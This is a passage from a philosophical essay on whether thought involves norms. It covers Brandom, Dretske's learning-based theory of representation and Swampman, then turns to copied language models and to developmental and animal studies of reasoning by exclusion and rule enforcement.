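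He offers this as a reason for scepticism, not as a proof, and language models challenge it. Running a trained model takes only simple arithmetic, so if such a model ever took part in giving and asking for reasons, it would be an example of what Brandom doubted. He could reply that developers found the right arrangement by training the model, not by analysing the ability to talk. In the same book, he distinguishes training from assembling abilities step by step. But this reply concerns how the model acquired its abilities, while his argument was about which abilities can be made out of which.

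The book appeared long before chatbots were in wide use, as did an interview that Frápolli and Wischin published in 2019 as *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle*. Most of the work applying Brandom's theory to language models is by other people. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose the theory as an alternative to *distributional semantics*, which explains a word's meaning by the words that appear around it in text. The proposal is natural, because a text-only model can learn moves between sentences.

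Still, Brandom's view covers who is responsible for a claim as well as what the claim means. Lauer illustrates this with books and computer screens, whose signs have content for readers but not for the book or the computer. If a chatbot printed "The coin is copper" and the coin was not copper, the chatbot itself would be wrong, in Brandom's sense, only if the commitment to that claim were its own.

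## Dretske on norms that come from intentions

Brandom explains making a claim, whether true or false, in terms of what the speaker makes herself responsible for. Dretske treated truth and responsibility separately, and thought that what a person ought to believe depends on what she wants the belief for.

### An arrow that points away from Chicago

In *Norms, History and the Mental* (2001), an essay first published a year earlier under a slightly longer title, Dretske examined an argument about minds and their past. Everyone agrees that minds evolved. Some philosophers add that nothing could have a mind without the right history, just as a stone shaped like a shell isn't a fossil unless a real shell left it behind. Many of them argue like this:

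- Thought involves norms, so there is a way that judgments are supposed to be, whatever they are actually like.
- Only a process such as natural selection or learning can create a difference between how something is and how it is supposed to be.
- Therefore, nothing can think unless it has a history of that kind.

Dretske accepted the conclusion but didn't think this argument established it, because he doubted that thought involves norms. He compared a belief with an arrow on a road sign. The arrow either points to Chicago or it doesn't, and anyone with a map and a compass can find out which. If it points away from Chicago, nothing is wrong with it unless somebody's purpose requires it to point there. It ought to point to Chicago if the highway department put it up to guide drivers there, but it can point anywhere if a film crew put it up as scenery.

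Dretske thought the same was true of beliefs. When an adult judges that a white card under a hidden red lamp is red, the card's colour is enough to make her belief false. If she is choosing paper for wedding invitations, she also has a reason to want a true belief about the colour. But on Dretske's view, if she had no purpose at all, not even curiosity, there would be nothing she ought to believe.

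The comparison is incomplete because the adult's belief, unlike the arrow, didn't get its meaning from people. Dretske therefore has to explain, without relying on an interpreter or an "ought", how a state of her brain can be about the card. His explanation also gives him his own reason for thinking that minds need a history.

### What a doorbell can't get wrong

Dretske started with the kind of meaning that smoke has when it means fire, which he called *indicating*. A ringing doorbell normally indicates that someone is pressing the button. As Feser (2010) explains Dretske's example, if faulty wiring makes the bell ring by itself, the ringing indicates only that current is flowing in the circuit, which is true. We may call it a false signal of a visitor, but only because we use doorbells to find out about visitors.

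Beliefs, unlike natural signs, can be false. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske used learning to explain how. Suppose a state inside an animal indicates a condition *F*, and learning gives this state control over the animal's movements because it indicates *F*. The state then acquires the *function* of indicating *F*. If it later occurs without *F*, it misrepresents the world.

Brandom describes projects like this as "conceptual engineering" rather than the traditional analysis of concepts. The description suits Dretske, who called a 1994 paper "If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works". So imagine a small robot whose battery charger stands under a lamp. Inside the robot, switch A closes when bright light reaches a sensor on its front, and switch B closes when its motor is hot. Each switch has a connection to the wheels. The strength of that connection, *w*, is the probability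 that the robot drives forward when the switch closes, and both connections start at 0.5. After each drive, the program sets *r* to 1 if the robot reached the charger and to 0 if it didn't. It then adjusts the connection that started the drive:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + 0.1\,(r - w)$$

One success raises a connection from 0.5 to 0.55, and one failure lowers it to 0.45. Suppose that driving forward reaches the charger nine times in ten when switch A is closed, but only twice in ten when switch B is, since a hot motor doesn't indicate where the charger is. After a few hundred drives, A's connection will hover around 0.9 and B's around 0.2.

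Switch A now controls the wheels because it indicated that the lamp was ahead, and the charger was under the lamp. On Dretske's theory, it has therefore acquired the function of indicating the lamp. If someone then raises the blinds, sunlight closes switch A and the robot drives into the window. The closed switch now represents a lamp that isn't there, whereas before the training it would only have indicated bright light.

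Fodor raised a problem for an earlier version of this theory. If the blinds had been up during training, sunlight would have closed the switch too. So perhaps the switch indicated lamp-or-sunlight, and the robot has made no error. Dretske can answer that sunlight never led the robot to its charger, so it doesn't explain why the connection grew stronger. But the charger explains the stronger connection at least as well as the lamp does, so Dretske still has to say why the switch represents one and not the other. Theories based on natural selection face the same problem with the frog and the fly, and appealing to learning doesn't remove it.

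### Why a belief needs a past

Dretske required a history because he wanted beliefs to explain what people do. When a soprano breaks a glass by singing a high note, the word she sings has a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. Dretske worried that beliefs might be like this too, with the physical state of the brain causing what people do regardless of what that state means.

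Dretske separated the question of why the robot's wheels turned just now from the question of why switch A, and not switch B, controls them. The wheels turned because switch A closed. Switch A controls them because it indicated the lamp, so what the switch means helps to explain the robot's behaviour. This second explanation is about the past, which is why a belief needs a past, but it involves no claim about what the robot ought to do.

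This partly answers the complaint that content fixed by history can't cause anything. What switch A indicated last month explains how the robot got its present wiring, but that wiring would move the wheels today no matter how the robot had got it.

For Dretske, the relevant history also has to be the individual's own. Some moths swerve or dive when they hear the cries of a hunting bat. A signal in the moth's nervous system indicates bats, and natural selection has given it that function. But the signal came to control this particular moth's wings because similar signals in its ancestors had indicated bats, not because of anything it indicated in this moth. Dretske concluded that the signal's meaning doesn't explain what this moth does, and he didn't count the signal as a belief.

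Switch A has a job, and it fails to do that job when the robot heads for the window. Like the frog's wiring, the switch is therefore subject to a norm in the broad sense. Dretske can't deny this without giving up his account of misrepresentation, but he can still deny that anyone *ought* to have done anything differently.

Papineau and Tanney (1999), in *Normativity and Judgement*, debated whether such "oughts" are a problem for a scientific view of the mind. Like Millikan, Papineau explains content by biological functions, but he denies that these functions prescribe anything. His knuckles, he says, may have evolved for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that he ought to hit anyone. So Millikan's "norms" and Dretske's denial of norms are easier to reconcile than they sound.

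### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, which philosophers call Swampman. Swampman seems to greet Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and that it doesn't mean anything by the sounds it makes.

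Millikan had described a similar accident three years earlier and reached a similar verdict. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes both passages and observes that Swampman is abnormal in both his individual development and the history of his species. He never learned anything and has no ancestors. On Dretske's theory, the lack of learning alone means that he has no beliefs.

Dretske illustrated the point with his own car in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). Lightning strikes a junkyard and assembles a copy of his old Toyota, except that the needle of the copy's fuel gauge doesn't move with the level of petrol. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, so there is nothing it is failing to do, and it isn't broken. Anyone who wanted to drive the car to work would still call the gauge broken, as Dretske's later essay would lead us to expect, because the driver's purposes provide a standard that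 the gauge's history doesn't.

Swampman wouldn't lack beliefs for long. Suppose he touches a hot stove on his first morning and afterwards keeps away from it. A state of his brain now controls his hand because of what it indicated, which is how states acquire functions on Dretske's theory. After some months he might have thousands of beliefs. His friends would never notice any change, and he would have been telling them all along that he remembered them.

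Many philosophers find this incredible, and Fodor thought such consequences should embarrass anyone who makes content depend on history. If Swampman borrowed a car and deliberately drove it at someone, few people would excuse him on the ground that he was a day old and so had no intentions. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* reports a compromise suggested by the philosopher Joseph Levine, that even if Swampman can't think about water, he might have a concept of a watery substance. The paper rejects this suggestion, and it is hard to see how it helps, because "watery" has a content too, and Swampman has no more history with watery things than with water.

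Defenders of Dretske can say that a theory of belief should tell us what beliefs are in the actual world, where everything that acts as Swampman does has learned a great deal. Chemists who discovered that water is H₂O didn't have to worry about an imaginary liquid that only looks like water. This reply is fair if the theory only identifies what beliefs happen to be, but weaker if the theory is meant to show that content explains behaviour. Swampman finds his way to Davidson's house as reliably as Davidson would have, and a psychologist who attributed beliefs to him would predict his movements accurately.

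### Copying a trained model

Companies often copy a trained language model by loading its parameters, also called *weights*, onto other machines, sometimes thousands of them. None of these machines has learned anything, so each might seem to be a Swampman.

The comparison fails because Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence, while a copied file resembles the original because somebody copied it. If training strengthened an internal state because the state carried information about tomatoes, that history also explains why the copy contains the state. The true counterpart of Swampman would be an identical file that a random number generator happened to produce. A historical theory would deny that the resulting model's states represent anything.

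Dretske's own version of the theory makes the ordinary copy harder to classify. He required learning in the individual's own lifetime, and a copy could be like the moth, which inherited its wiring from successful ancestors. But it is much less clear that a copied model is a different learner from the original than that a moth is a different animal from its ancestors. Developers often train one model on many machines at once, each with its own copy of the weights, and combine the adjustments from all of them. If the learner is the model, rather than any machine that runs it, then every copy has the history that Dretske required. He wrote about animals, which each have only one body, and his theory gives no rule for deciding whether copies are one learner or many.

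### Reasons to want the truth

Papineau gives the fullest account of where the "oughts" of belief come from if they don't come from content. In his exchange with Tanney, he treats truth as a descriptive property, like the speed of a car. If you want a fast car, you ought to keep the engine tuned, but there is no special kind of "automotive" obligation behind this advice (Papineau 2013, *There Are No Norms of Belief*). In the same way, doctors ought to have true beliefs about diseases because people's health depends on it, and a football fan ought to have true beliefs about the fixture list because he wants to see the matches.

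Truth is useful for nearly everyone, since people who act sensibly on true beliefs get what they want. But this applies only to beliefs that affect what someone does. Papineau sees nothing wrong with a false belief about the number of blades of grass on his lawn if he keeps it to himself and nothing depends on it. He also describes a man, John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. John feels well, is confident that he doesn't have it and doesn't take the test. His false belief makes him happier, and Papineau says John has done nothing wrong.

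Other philosophers have argued that a rule requiring true beliefs would be hard even to state. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi considered the rule that you ought to believe something if and only if it is true. Like the conclusion of the simple argument, this rule requires more than anyone can do. It also fails to forbid false beliefs, since it implies only that you have no obligation to hold them. Daniel Whiting replaced "ought" with "may", as some defenders of the simple argument do, so that the rule forbids false beliefs without requiring anyone to believe every truth.

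Glüer and Wikforss also object that such a rule comes too late to guide anyone. To apply it to the card, the adult must first decide whether the card is red, and by then she already has her belief. Papineau grants this but thinks the rule can still guide her indirectly. Someone who wants to avoid error can adopt a policy of checking the lighting or asking an expert before deciding.

He is right about that, so this objection doesn't rule out a norm of truth. But it does show that the useful advice is all about means, which is what we would expect if people ought to seek the truth only when they have some reason to want it.

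### The case for a norm in belief itself

Someone can suppose or hope that a white card is red without making a mistake, but not believe it. Boghossian, whose earlier work contains the simple argument about "red", argued in 2003 that this distinguishes belief from other attitudes. To believe something is to be in a state that one ought to be in only if it is true. He added that we understand a content such as "the card is red" mainly through what it would be to believe it, and that content is therefore normative too.

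The British philosopher Ralph Wedgwood had defended a related view a year earlier. He held that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, that this is a genuine norm, and that being subject to it is part of what it is to be a belief. Other norms, such as the demand for good evidence, follow from it. Unlike a mere list of rules for thinking, this view explains why the rules belong together.

Boghossian's step from belief to content is the weaker part of the case. Even if nobody could understand "the card is red" without knowing what it is to believe it, that is a fact about how people understand contents and doesn't show that a norm gives a state its content. Dretske's robot suggests how a state could get content without a norm.

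Papineau offers another account of how belief differs from desire. Each desire has the biological function of bringing about a certain result, such as getting food. A belief's function is to carry information that helps whatever desires are active at the time, rather than to bring about a result of its own, so the belief has to match the world. Belief "aims at truth" in this sense, with no need for an "ought".

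Papineau then asks us to imagine a community of "schmelievers". Like us, they have states that are caused by perception, guide action, and have the function of tracking the truth. But they have no general practice of requiring one another's states to be true, and no sense of such a requirement. They take care to find the truth when they need it, because a bridge might fall down or a child is ill, but otherwise they don't bother. Papineau sees nothing wrong with what they are doing.

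Wedgwood could insist that schmelievers don't have beliefs, since they don't recognise the norm. But they can expect rain, take umbrellas and be surprised by sunshine, and it seems to matter little whether we call the state that made them take the umbrellas a "belief". The example is less effective against Brandom, who would ask what determines the content of their states if nobody holds anyone to any norms. Papineau's answer relies on biological functions. His argument therefore supports Dretske's view only if a theory of that kind can explain content without presupposing norms, and he describes his main thesis as conditional on having such a theory.

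### Intentions have content too

An intention is about something, just as a belief is. If norms come from intentions, Dretske may seem to have explained norms by something that already depends on norms.

Dretske can say that norms come from intentions without arguing in a circle, because he doesn't use norms to explain content. On his theory, brain states get their content from what they indicated and what learning did with them. Some of those states make up a person's intentions, and norms come from those intentions. The account would be circular if he also held that thoughts get their content from norms, but he rejects that claim.

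A more troublesome version of the objection uses Anscombe's shopper, who intends to buy butter but buys margarine. The content of his intention makes this a mistake, so here content does seem to bring a norm with it. Dretske's best reply is that the norm comes from the *intending*. If the man had only imagined or feared buying butter, his state would have had the same content, but buying margarine would not have been a mistake.

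But then why should intending or wanting something create an "ought" at all? Suppose a burglar wants to get into a house, and the only way in is to break a window. It doesn't follow that he ought to break the window, since he ought not to be there. At most, he ought to break the window *if* he is going to burgle the house, and this leaves him free to give up the plan instead. In a note to his 1999 paper, Papineau credits the philosopher John Broome with persuading him that no plain "ought" follows from a desire and a fact about how to satisfy it.

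The intention-based view still contains an "ought", which connects ends with means, so it doesn't reduce norms to psychological facts. Neither Dretske nor Papineau explains where that "ought" comes from. Papineau replies that every philosopher has to make sense of advice such as "tune your car if you want it to go fast", so the problem is not specific to belief. That seems right, and the view does make progress by leaving one kind of norm to explain instead of two.

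### Evidence that nobody asked for

Truth seems to be a standard for belief whatever the believer wants. The American philosopher Thomas Kelly used examples like this one. Suppose you are going to see a film and don't want to know how it ends. A stranger in the queue tells you that the detective did it. You now have a reason to believe that the detective did it, and it would be odd to say that you lack this reason because you would rather not know.

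Papineau's examples don't quite deal with this. John avoids the test for his cancer, but he doesn't see a positive result and go on believing that he is well. Papineau notices that all his cases are of this kind, and allows that people may have no choice about matching their beliefs to the evidence they already have. His explanation is that beliefs can help us act successfully only if they are controlled by evidence rather than by our wishes, so we evolved to respond to evidence whether we like it or not.

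He adds that being unable to avoid doing something doesn't mean you ought to do it. If you have bet a large sum that you won't blink and something flies towards your eye, you will blink anyway, even though it's the wrong thing to do. Similarly, you can't help believing the stranger in the queue, but this doesn't show that you ought to believe him.

Papineau compares the word "reason" with "best" in chess. There may be a best move in a position even if you don't care about winning and your opponent is a child who will cry if she loses, but it doesn't follow that you ought to make it. On this view, the stranger's remark supports a belief about the film by making that belief likely to be true, but this doesn't settle whether you ought to have the belief.

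The comparison with chess is helpful but not entirely convincing. A person can stop playing chess, and then the best move no longer matters to her, but she can't stop having beliefs. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that people can't even decide to believe something regardless of whether it is true, because they couldn't then seriously think of it as a belief. When someone asks herself whether she believes the card is red, she looks at the card and doesn't consider what she would gain by believing it. Evolution could explain why she does this. But from her own point of view, if the card is white, that seems to settle what to believe, and she doesn't first check whether she wants the truth.

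Papineau's argument is strong against a duty to seek the truth, since it is hard to find anything wrong with having no opinion, or a careless one, about blades of grass. It is weaker against a requirement to respond to evidence one already has. Perhaps his opponents can claim at most that anyone thinking about a question is subject to the norm of truth while she thinks about it. That norm would apply only to creatures that ask themselves questions.

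### What a wrong answer is to the system that gives it

Dretske distinguished a state that can be false from a purpose that a false state can frustrate. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food when a tone sounds has both. If a creaking hinge triggers the state that the rat uses to detect the tone, the rat presses the lever, gets nothing and stays hungry. The rat probably has no notion of a true belief, but the false state still leaves it worse off, judged by its own purpose of getting food.

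| Case | Can it represent something falsely, on Dretske's theory? | Whose purposes make this a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| A doorbell with faulty wiring | Only as people use it | The household's |
| The robot that heads for the window | Yes | Its owner's |
| A rat that takes a creak for the tone | Yes | The rat's |
| Swampman in his first minute | No | Other people's |

The robot is the most relevant case for artificial systems. Unlike a doorbell, it has a state that misrepresents the window, but it doesn't want to reach the charger. Its program raised a number when the robot got there, and the engineers chose that number because they wanted a robot that could recharge itself. An engineer studying how sunlight confuses robots might have been pleased to see it hit the glass.

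Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot for the usual dose of a drug, and the answer is ten times too high. The answer is false, and if training gave the chatbot internal states about doses, one of those states may have misrepresented the dose too. The error is serious because the pharmacist wants to treat a patient safely. The same answer would have suited a crime writer who wanted a plausible but fatal dose for a story. A chatbot with no intentions of its own would have nothing at stake in either conversation, and it would have gone wrong only by its users' standards.

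The word "reward" can obscure this. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske explained a desire as a state that makes some result rewarding to an animal, as hunger does with food. The rewards in a model's training are numbers that reflect what the developers want, and the model receives none in ordinary use after training. So training with rewards doesn't show that the model wants anything. But training might still have given the model purposes of its own, as evolution did with rats. If such a model got the departure time wrong while booking a flight, it would spoil its own plan as well as the traveller's.

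## What infants, animals and isolated children show about social training

Dretske's rat can make a mistake by its own standards without another rat to correct it. Brandom can accept this if he claims only that society creates the norms of claiming and inferring. But if a creature can treat one fact as ruling out another before anyone has trained it to, part of what he attributes to social practice comes before that practice.

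Psychologists aren't allowed to raise a child in isolation to test whether the norms of thought are learned from others, so they have studied infants who can't yet speak, animals, and deaf children who grew up without a language they could perceive.

### An umbrella, a doll and a cup

If a waiter says that the beef tacos have run out and the only other filling is chicken, a customer knows that chicken is left. Logicians call this inference the *disjunctive syllogism* (A or B; not A; therefore B). In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues (2018) tested whether infants who have barely begun to talk can make it.

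In one experiment, infants watched short films of an umbrella and a doll with identical tops. A screen hides both objects, and a cup scoops up one of them from behind it, so that only the top shows above the rim. The screen then drops to reveal the umbrella. An infant who reasons by elimination should expect the cup to contain the doll, but half the time it contains a second umbrella. Infants tend to look longer at events they didn't expect, and they looked longer when the cup contained the second umbrella.

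They might have done so only because they saw the same object twice in a row. A second set of films tests this explanation. The screen stays up, and nobody sees inside the cup. The umbrella comes out from behind the screen and goes back, and then either the umbrella or the doll comes out. Here the umbrella is expected, even though it is the repeated object, and the doll is surprising because it should be in the cup. Each row of the table gives average looking times for 24 infants.

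| Films | Age | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup shows its contents | 19 months | 7.7 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| The cup shows its contents | 12 months | 6.2 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| The cup's contents stay hidden | 19 months | 4.9 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| The cup's contents stay hidden | 12 months | 4.2 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

In a third set of films, the cup scooped up its object in full view, so infants did not have to work out what was in it. When they did have to work it out, their pupils widened more, which can be a sign of mental effort. They also shifted their gaze from the visible object to the cup in 71% of trials, compared with 50% when they had seen what went into the cup. Thirty adults who watched similar films reacted in much the same way.

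Halberda's commentary on the experiment, *Logic in babies* (2018), concluded that 12-month-olds can already use the process of elimination. A defender of the built-in view can cite this, because no parent has yet told these infants anything like "It's red, so it isn't green." A defender of the social-practice view can reply that the infants have lived among talking adults for a year. But that year hardly included lessons in the use of "or". ICREA, a Catalan research institute, summarizes later work in *Infants use logic to reduce uncertainty in learning*, which reports signs of the same reasoning in 19-month-olds from both monolingual and bilingual homes. That evidence suggests that reasoning by elimination helps children learn words, rather than resulting from word learning.

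### Keeping track without "or"

Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, suggest a simpler explanation, in which an infant just keeps a mental record of the objects and updates it. The record starts with an umbrella and a doll. Once the cup has taken something away, the infant no longer knows where each object is. When she sees the umbrella by the screen, she matches the remaining object, the doll, to the remaining place, the cup. She never considers that the umbrella might be in the cup, so she doesn't need "or" or "not". Updating the record would also take effort just when the infants' pupils widened. Jasbi and colleagues also complained that the researchers had not fixed their analyses in advance, and that the difference in gaze shifts was not statistically significant for the 12-month-olds alone.

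*The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy* (Feiman, Mody and Carey, 2022) therefore used a task with only one object, which a child can't solve by matching one leftover item to another. An experimenter hides a ball in one of two buckets behind a screen. She removes the screen, turns one bucket upside down to show that it is empty, and lets the child search. Fourteen-month-olds went to the correct bucket in 44% of trials and 17-month-olds in 51%, with 24 children in each group. Both results are consistent with guessing. In an earlier experiment, 23-month-olds had chosen correctly 79% of the time.

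The younger children may have gone to the empty bucket because the experimenter had just been handling it. Feiman and colleagues tried a version that drew attention to both buckets, and a different task with a toy that lit up for some blocks but not others. Across their five experiments, infants failed at 15 months, had fragile success at 17 months and succeeded reliably by 20 months.

The evidence from older children is more confusing. In *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3*, Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2022) hid one prize in a single container and another in one of a pair. Only the single container was certain to hold a prize, yet three-year-olds chose one of the pair almost half the time. The researchers think these children guess which of the pair holds the prize and treat the guess as a fact, without representing two possibilities. Another group had reported that children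 between two and a half and three do well on a modified task with four containers. In *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?*, Leahy, Huemer and colleagues replicated that success but found that it disappeared in a simpler three-container task.

Other results suggest the opposite. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, found that 36 toddlers, aged 2.3 to 3.2 years, used elimination to learn new words, to learn facts about a person and to pick the winner of a race. Wang and Cesana-Arlotti (2025), in *Core Logic*, report that 14-month-olds were surprised when someone acted against a preference that the infants could have inferred only by elimination. Wang and Cesana-Arlotti registered their experiments in advance, which addresses one of the complaints about the 2018 study.

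It would be strange if one-year-olds had an ability that three-year-olds lacked. A 2022 review, *Thinking about possibilities*, describes two ways to avoid this conclusion. Older children may understand the possibilities but have trouble planning what to do about them, or infants may register both possibilities without being able to reason about how they are related. There is not yet enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

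But the debate about norms depends more on incompatibility than on "or". Even on Jasbi and colleagues' account, infants revise their record to keep it consistent, because one umbrella can't be in two places. This is similar to what Nell learned about red and green, but simpler. A shop's stock program may also reject an entry that puts the same umbrella in two branches, though, and few people would say that it is reasoning. The looking times show that infants detect something amiss, but not whether they take themselves to have been wrong.

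### Animals that skip the empty cup

The bucket task comes from research on animals. In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call hid food in one of two cups and then showed apes that one cup was empty. Chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos chose the other cup almost every time, from the first trial. Feiman and colleagues list later successes by at least some capuchin monkeys, elephants and African grey parrots. The parrots' success makes it harder to defend Brandom's grouping of parrots with sensors, because a sensor that plays "That's red" can't find food by ruling out the empty cup.

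But an animal could avoid the empty cup and try the other because it is the only one left, without becoming any surer that the food is there. A 2001 experiment separates these explanations. John Watson and colleagues hid an object behind one of three screens and timed how long searchers took to reach the last screen after finding nothing behind the first two. Five-year-olds sped up, as if they now knew where the object was, while dogs slowed down, as if they were becoming less sure of finding it.

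Call and Malinda Carpenter gave chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children a similar problem, with an object hidden in one of three tubes. A searcher who reasons by elimination and has found two tubes empty doesn't need to look into the third before reaching in. Both groups usually looked anyway, and reached without looking in about 20% of trials whether they had already checked one tube or two. But both skipped the look significantly more often when they had watched the experimenter hide the object.

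Monkeys also seem to act on their own uncertainty. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed two rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a memory test. A correct answer earned a peanut, and declining the test earned a less appealing pellet. In some trials they had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate when they chose the test than when they had to take it, which suggests that they declined when they had forgotten the picture.

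Hampton's result fits two explanations. Defenders of the built-in view can say that the monkeys are sensitive to the difference between remembering and not remembering, though nobody has ever asked them for a reason. Opponents can say that a faint memory came to trigger declining the test because declining had been rewarded, just as bright light came to drive Dretske's robot forward. Even on the second explanation, the monkeys respond to their own state and not only to the picture, which is more than Brandom's contrast between parrots and reporters would lead us to expect.

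### A puppet that plays the game wrongly

The best evidence for the social-practice view comes from children who have just learned a rule. In *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello had an adult teach children an invented game called "daxing". In one version, the player uses a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. The adult also tips the board so that the block slides in, but treats this as an accident. Then a puppet called Max announces that he will dax, and tips the board. In the control condition, the adult presents both actions as equally acceptable, and Max tips the board after saying only that he will show the child something.

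The first study had 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. The researchers distinguished protests in normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", from plain commands, such as "Take the stick!" Three-year-olds used normative language significantly more often when tipping the board was a mistake. Two-year-olds didn't, but both age groups protested more in that condition if commands are counted too.

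A second pair of studies, with 24 new children of each age, kept the game the same in both conditions and changed only what Max said. Three-year-olds often objected if he announced that he would dax and then just built something with the blocks, but they rarely objected to the same action if he had announced that he would build. Two-year-olds, who played a simpler version, showed the same pattern more weakly and again used no normative language. In later experiments, reported in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009), whether the puppet's action was a mistake depended on where he acted, not on what he announced.

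This is close to what Brandom describes. Max undertakes a commitment by saying "I'm going to dax", and the children hold him to it. They have no stake in his move, and they accept the same move if he hasn't undertaken to play. A defender of the built-in view could argue that the children must already have been ready to treat a game as something that can be played wrongly, because the adult showed them the game but never taught them to enforce its rules. But by the age of three, children have had plenty of correction at home, and these experiments can't separate a built-in readiness from the effects of that correction.

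Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much such protests reveal about normative understanding. A child who hears "I'm going to dax" and then sees building may object because the announcement led her to expect something else. The three-year-olds' choice of words makes this explanation less likely for them, but the two-year-olds only gave commands. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define games aren't social norms, so children's grasp of them is limited evidence about how they understand social norms. It traces the beginnings of normativity to emotional exchanges between infants and the people around them in the first year of life.

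In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that most six- and ten-month-olds preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down, a famous result that suggested infants judge others' conduct. But *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a replication in 37 laboratories, found no such preference. It tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. Of those in the social condition, 49.34% preferred the helper. This removes one of the more striking pieces of evidence for an inborn sense of right and wrong, though liking a helper would not have shown that an infant thought anyone *ought* to help.

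### Deaf children who invent their own signs

Most deaf children have hearing parents. If the parents don't sign and the child can't make out speech, she may spend her early years without a language she can learn from the people around her. Such children still communicate, using gestures of their own that researchers call *home sign*. The American psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow has studied these children since the 1970s.

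In 1998 Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared the gestures of four deaf children in the United States with those of four in Taiwan, all aged three or four. The children combined gestures into strings with a regular order. To say that a mouse is eating cheese, for example, a child would typically make the gesture for cheese before the one for eating. The two groups shared these patterns even though their mothers gestured differently, so the children probably hadn't copied the patterns from their mothers. Goldin-Meadow also describes home signers who gesture to themselves when alone and use gestures to comment on gestures.

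This is a problem for Sellars, because the children supplied the rule "cheese before eating", which no parent of a home signer had in mind. An opponent may reply that a regular order doesn't show that the children follow a rule. In 1993 Goldin-Meadow, Jenny Singleton and Jill Morford argued that one home signer had developed standards of form for his gestures, since he was far more consistent than hearing people who invented gestures on the spot. But consistency alone doesn't show that he had standards, because the forgetful clerks were consistent too. It would be stronger evidence if the child rejected a badly formed gesture, as Nell rejected "red and green all over".

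Home sign is less of a problem for Brandom's account. These children have no model for their language, but they still interact with other people. A mother who sees the gesture for juice brings juice, or shakes her head because there is none. She and her child may be keeping score on each other with very few signs. Brandom's account requires this kind of exchange, but not a teacher who already knows the rules. If mother and child are keeping score, home sign even helps with his problem about the first community, because it suggests that two people can build a shared practice when only one of them started with a language. It doesn't solve the problem, since the mother already lived under norms.

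### Is the claim about discursive thought testable?

Brandom can answer much of this evidence by saying that infants and apes have only practical intentionality, like a fox chasing a rabbit, while his claim concerns discursive intentionality. This answer is an evasion unless there is some way to tell which kind a creature has.

Brandom requires sensitivity to inference and incompatibility, and in his 2006 lecture he says that it shows in how a creature updates its beliefs, preferences and intentions. That sensitivity could therefore be tested. Other people aren't part of the test, so an animal or an infant could in principle pass it, and Call's apes come uncomfortably close to doing so. Feiman and colleagues point out that the cup task doesn't require full negation. An ape only has to treat "empty" and "contains the food" as *contraries*, meaning that they can't both be true, and Brandom's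 incompatibility is much the same kind of relation.

He could reply, as he could about Millikan's bacteria, that nobody holds the ape responsible for a claim. That is true, but if it is enough to show that the ape lacks discursive thought, he has defined discursive thought as requiring other people. No experiment with a solitary creature could then count against his view. His account would still usefully explain what it is to answer for a claim, but it would no longer explain where the ability to infer comes from.

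A bolder version of Brandom's claim, that some kinds of inference appear only in creatures that exchange reasons, remains testable. Becoming surer of the last option as the others are ruled out is a good candidate, since five-year-olds do it while dogs and chimpanzees apparently don't. If the results of Wang and Cesana-Arlotti hold up and no simpler explanation fits them, 14-month-olds do it too, which would count against the bolder version. Home signers could provide another test. If they made this inference at the usual age, though neither they nor the people around them had a sign for "or", that would count against Brandom. If they made it only after joining a signing community, that would support him.

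The evidence so far suggests that built-in abilities and social learning contribute different parts of the norms of thought. Apes have some sensitivity to when one thing rules out another, so that sensitivity doesn't depend on language. Children start holding others to rules at around two or three, after a great deal of social life. But the evidence doesn't show that apes treat ruling things out as a norm they ought to follow, or that social life alone leads children to hold others to rules.

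### Counting by twos

The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules*, describes something between following a rule and merely having a habit. Both sides tend to assume that a learner must be doing one or the other. In her example, a girl has learned to count by twos from hearing other people do it. She gets to 40 and says "42", and someone asks whether she should have said "43". She is surprised and insists that 42 comes next, even though she can't explain that each number is two more than the last and may not even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?"

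In Ginsborg's terms, the girl has a sense of *primitive normativity*. The girl takes "42" to fit what she has said so far, without relying on a rule she has grasped or deferring to other people, though she needed their example to get started. The same is true of a child who doesn't yet have the concept *green* but puts a green spoon in the box with the other green things because it seems to belong there.

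Training and natural tendencies explain why the girl says "42", just as they explain why a parrot trained on some green things says "green" at others. On Ginsborg's view, the girl differs from the parrot in taking her response to be appropriate. This helps with the bootstrapping problem of how children first acquire concepts. Children couldn't acquire the concept *green* by sorting green things if sorting already required the concept, and it is hard to see how sorting would lead to the concept if it were only a habit. A child who sees the green things as belonging together is partway to having the concept.

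Ginsborg uses the same idea to answer Kripke's sceptic. She says that to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum and, each time, to regard that answer as fitting one's earlier answers. If someone with this disposition forgets to carry the one and says 115, the answer is a mistake and not just an unusual output, because they failed to give the answer they were disposed to regard as appropriate.

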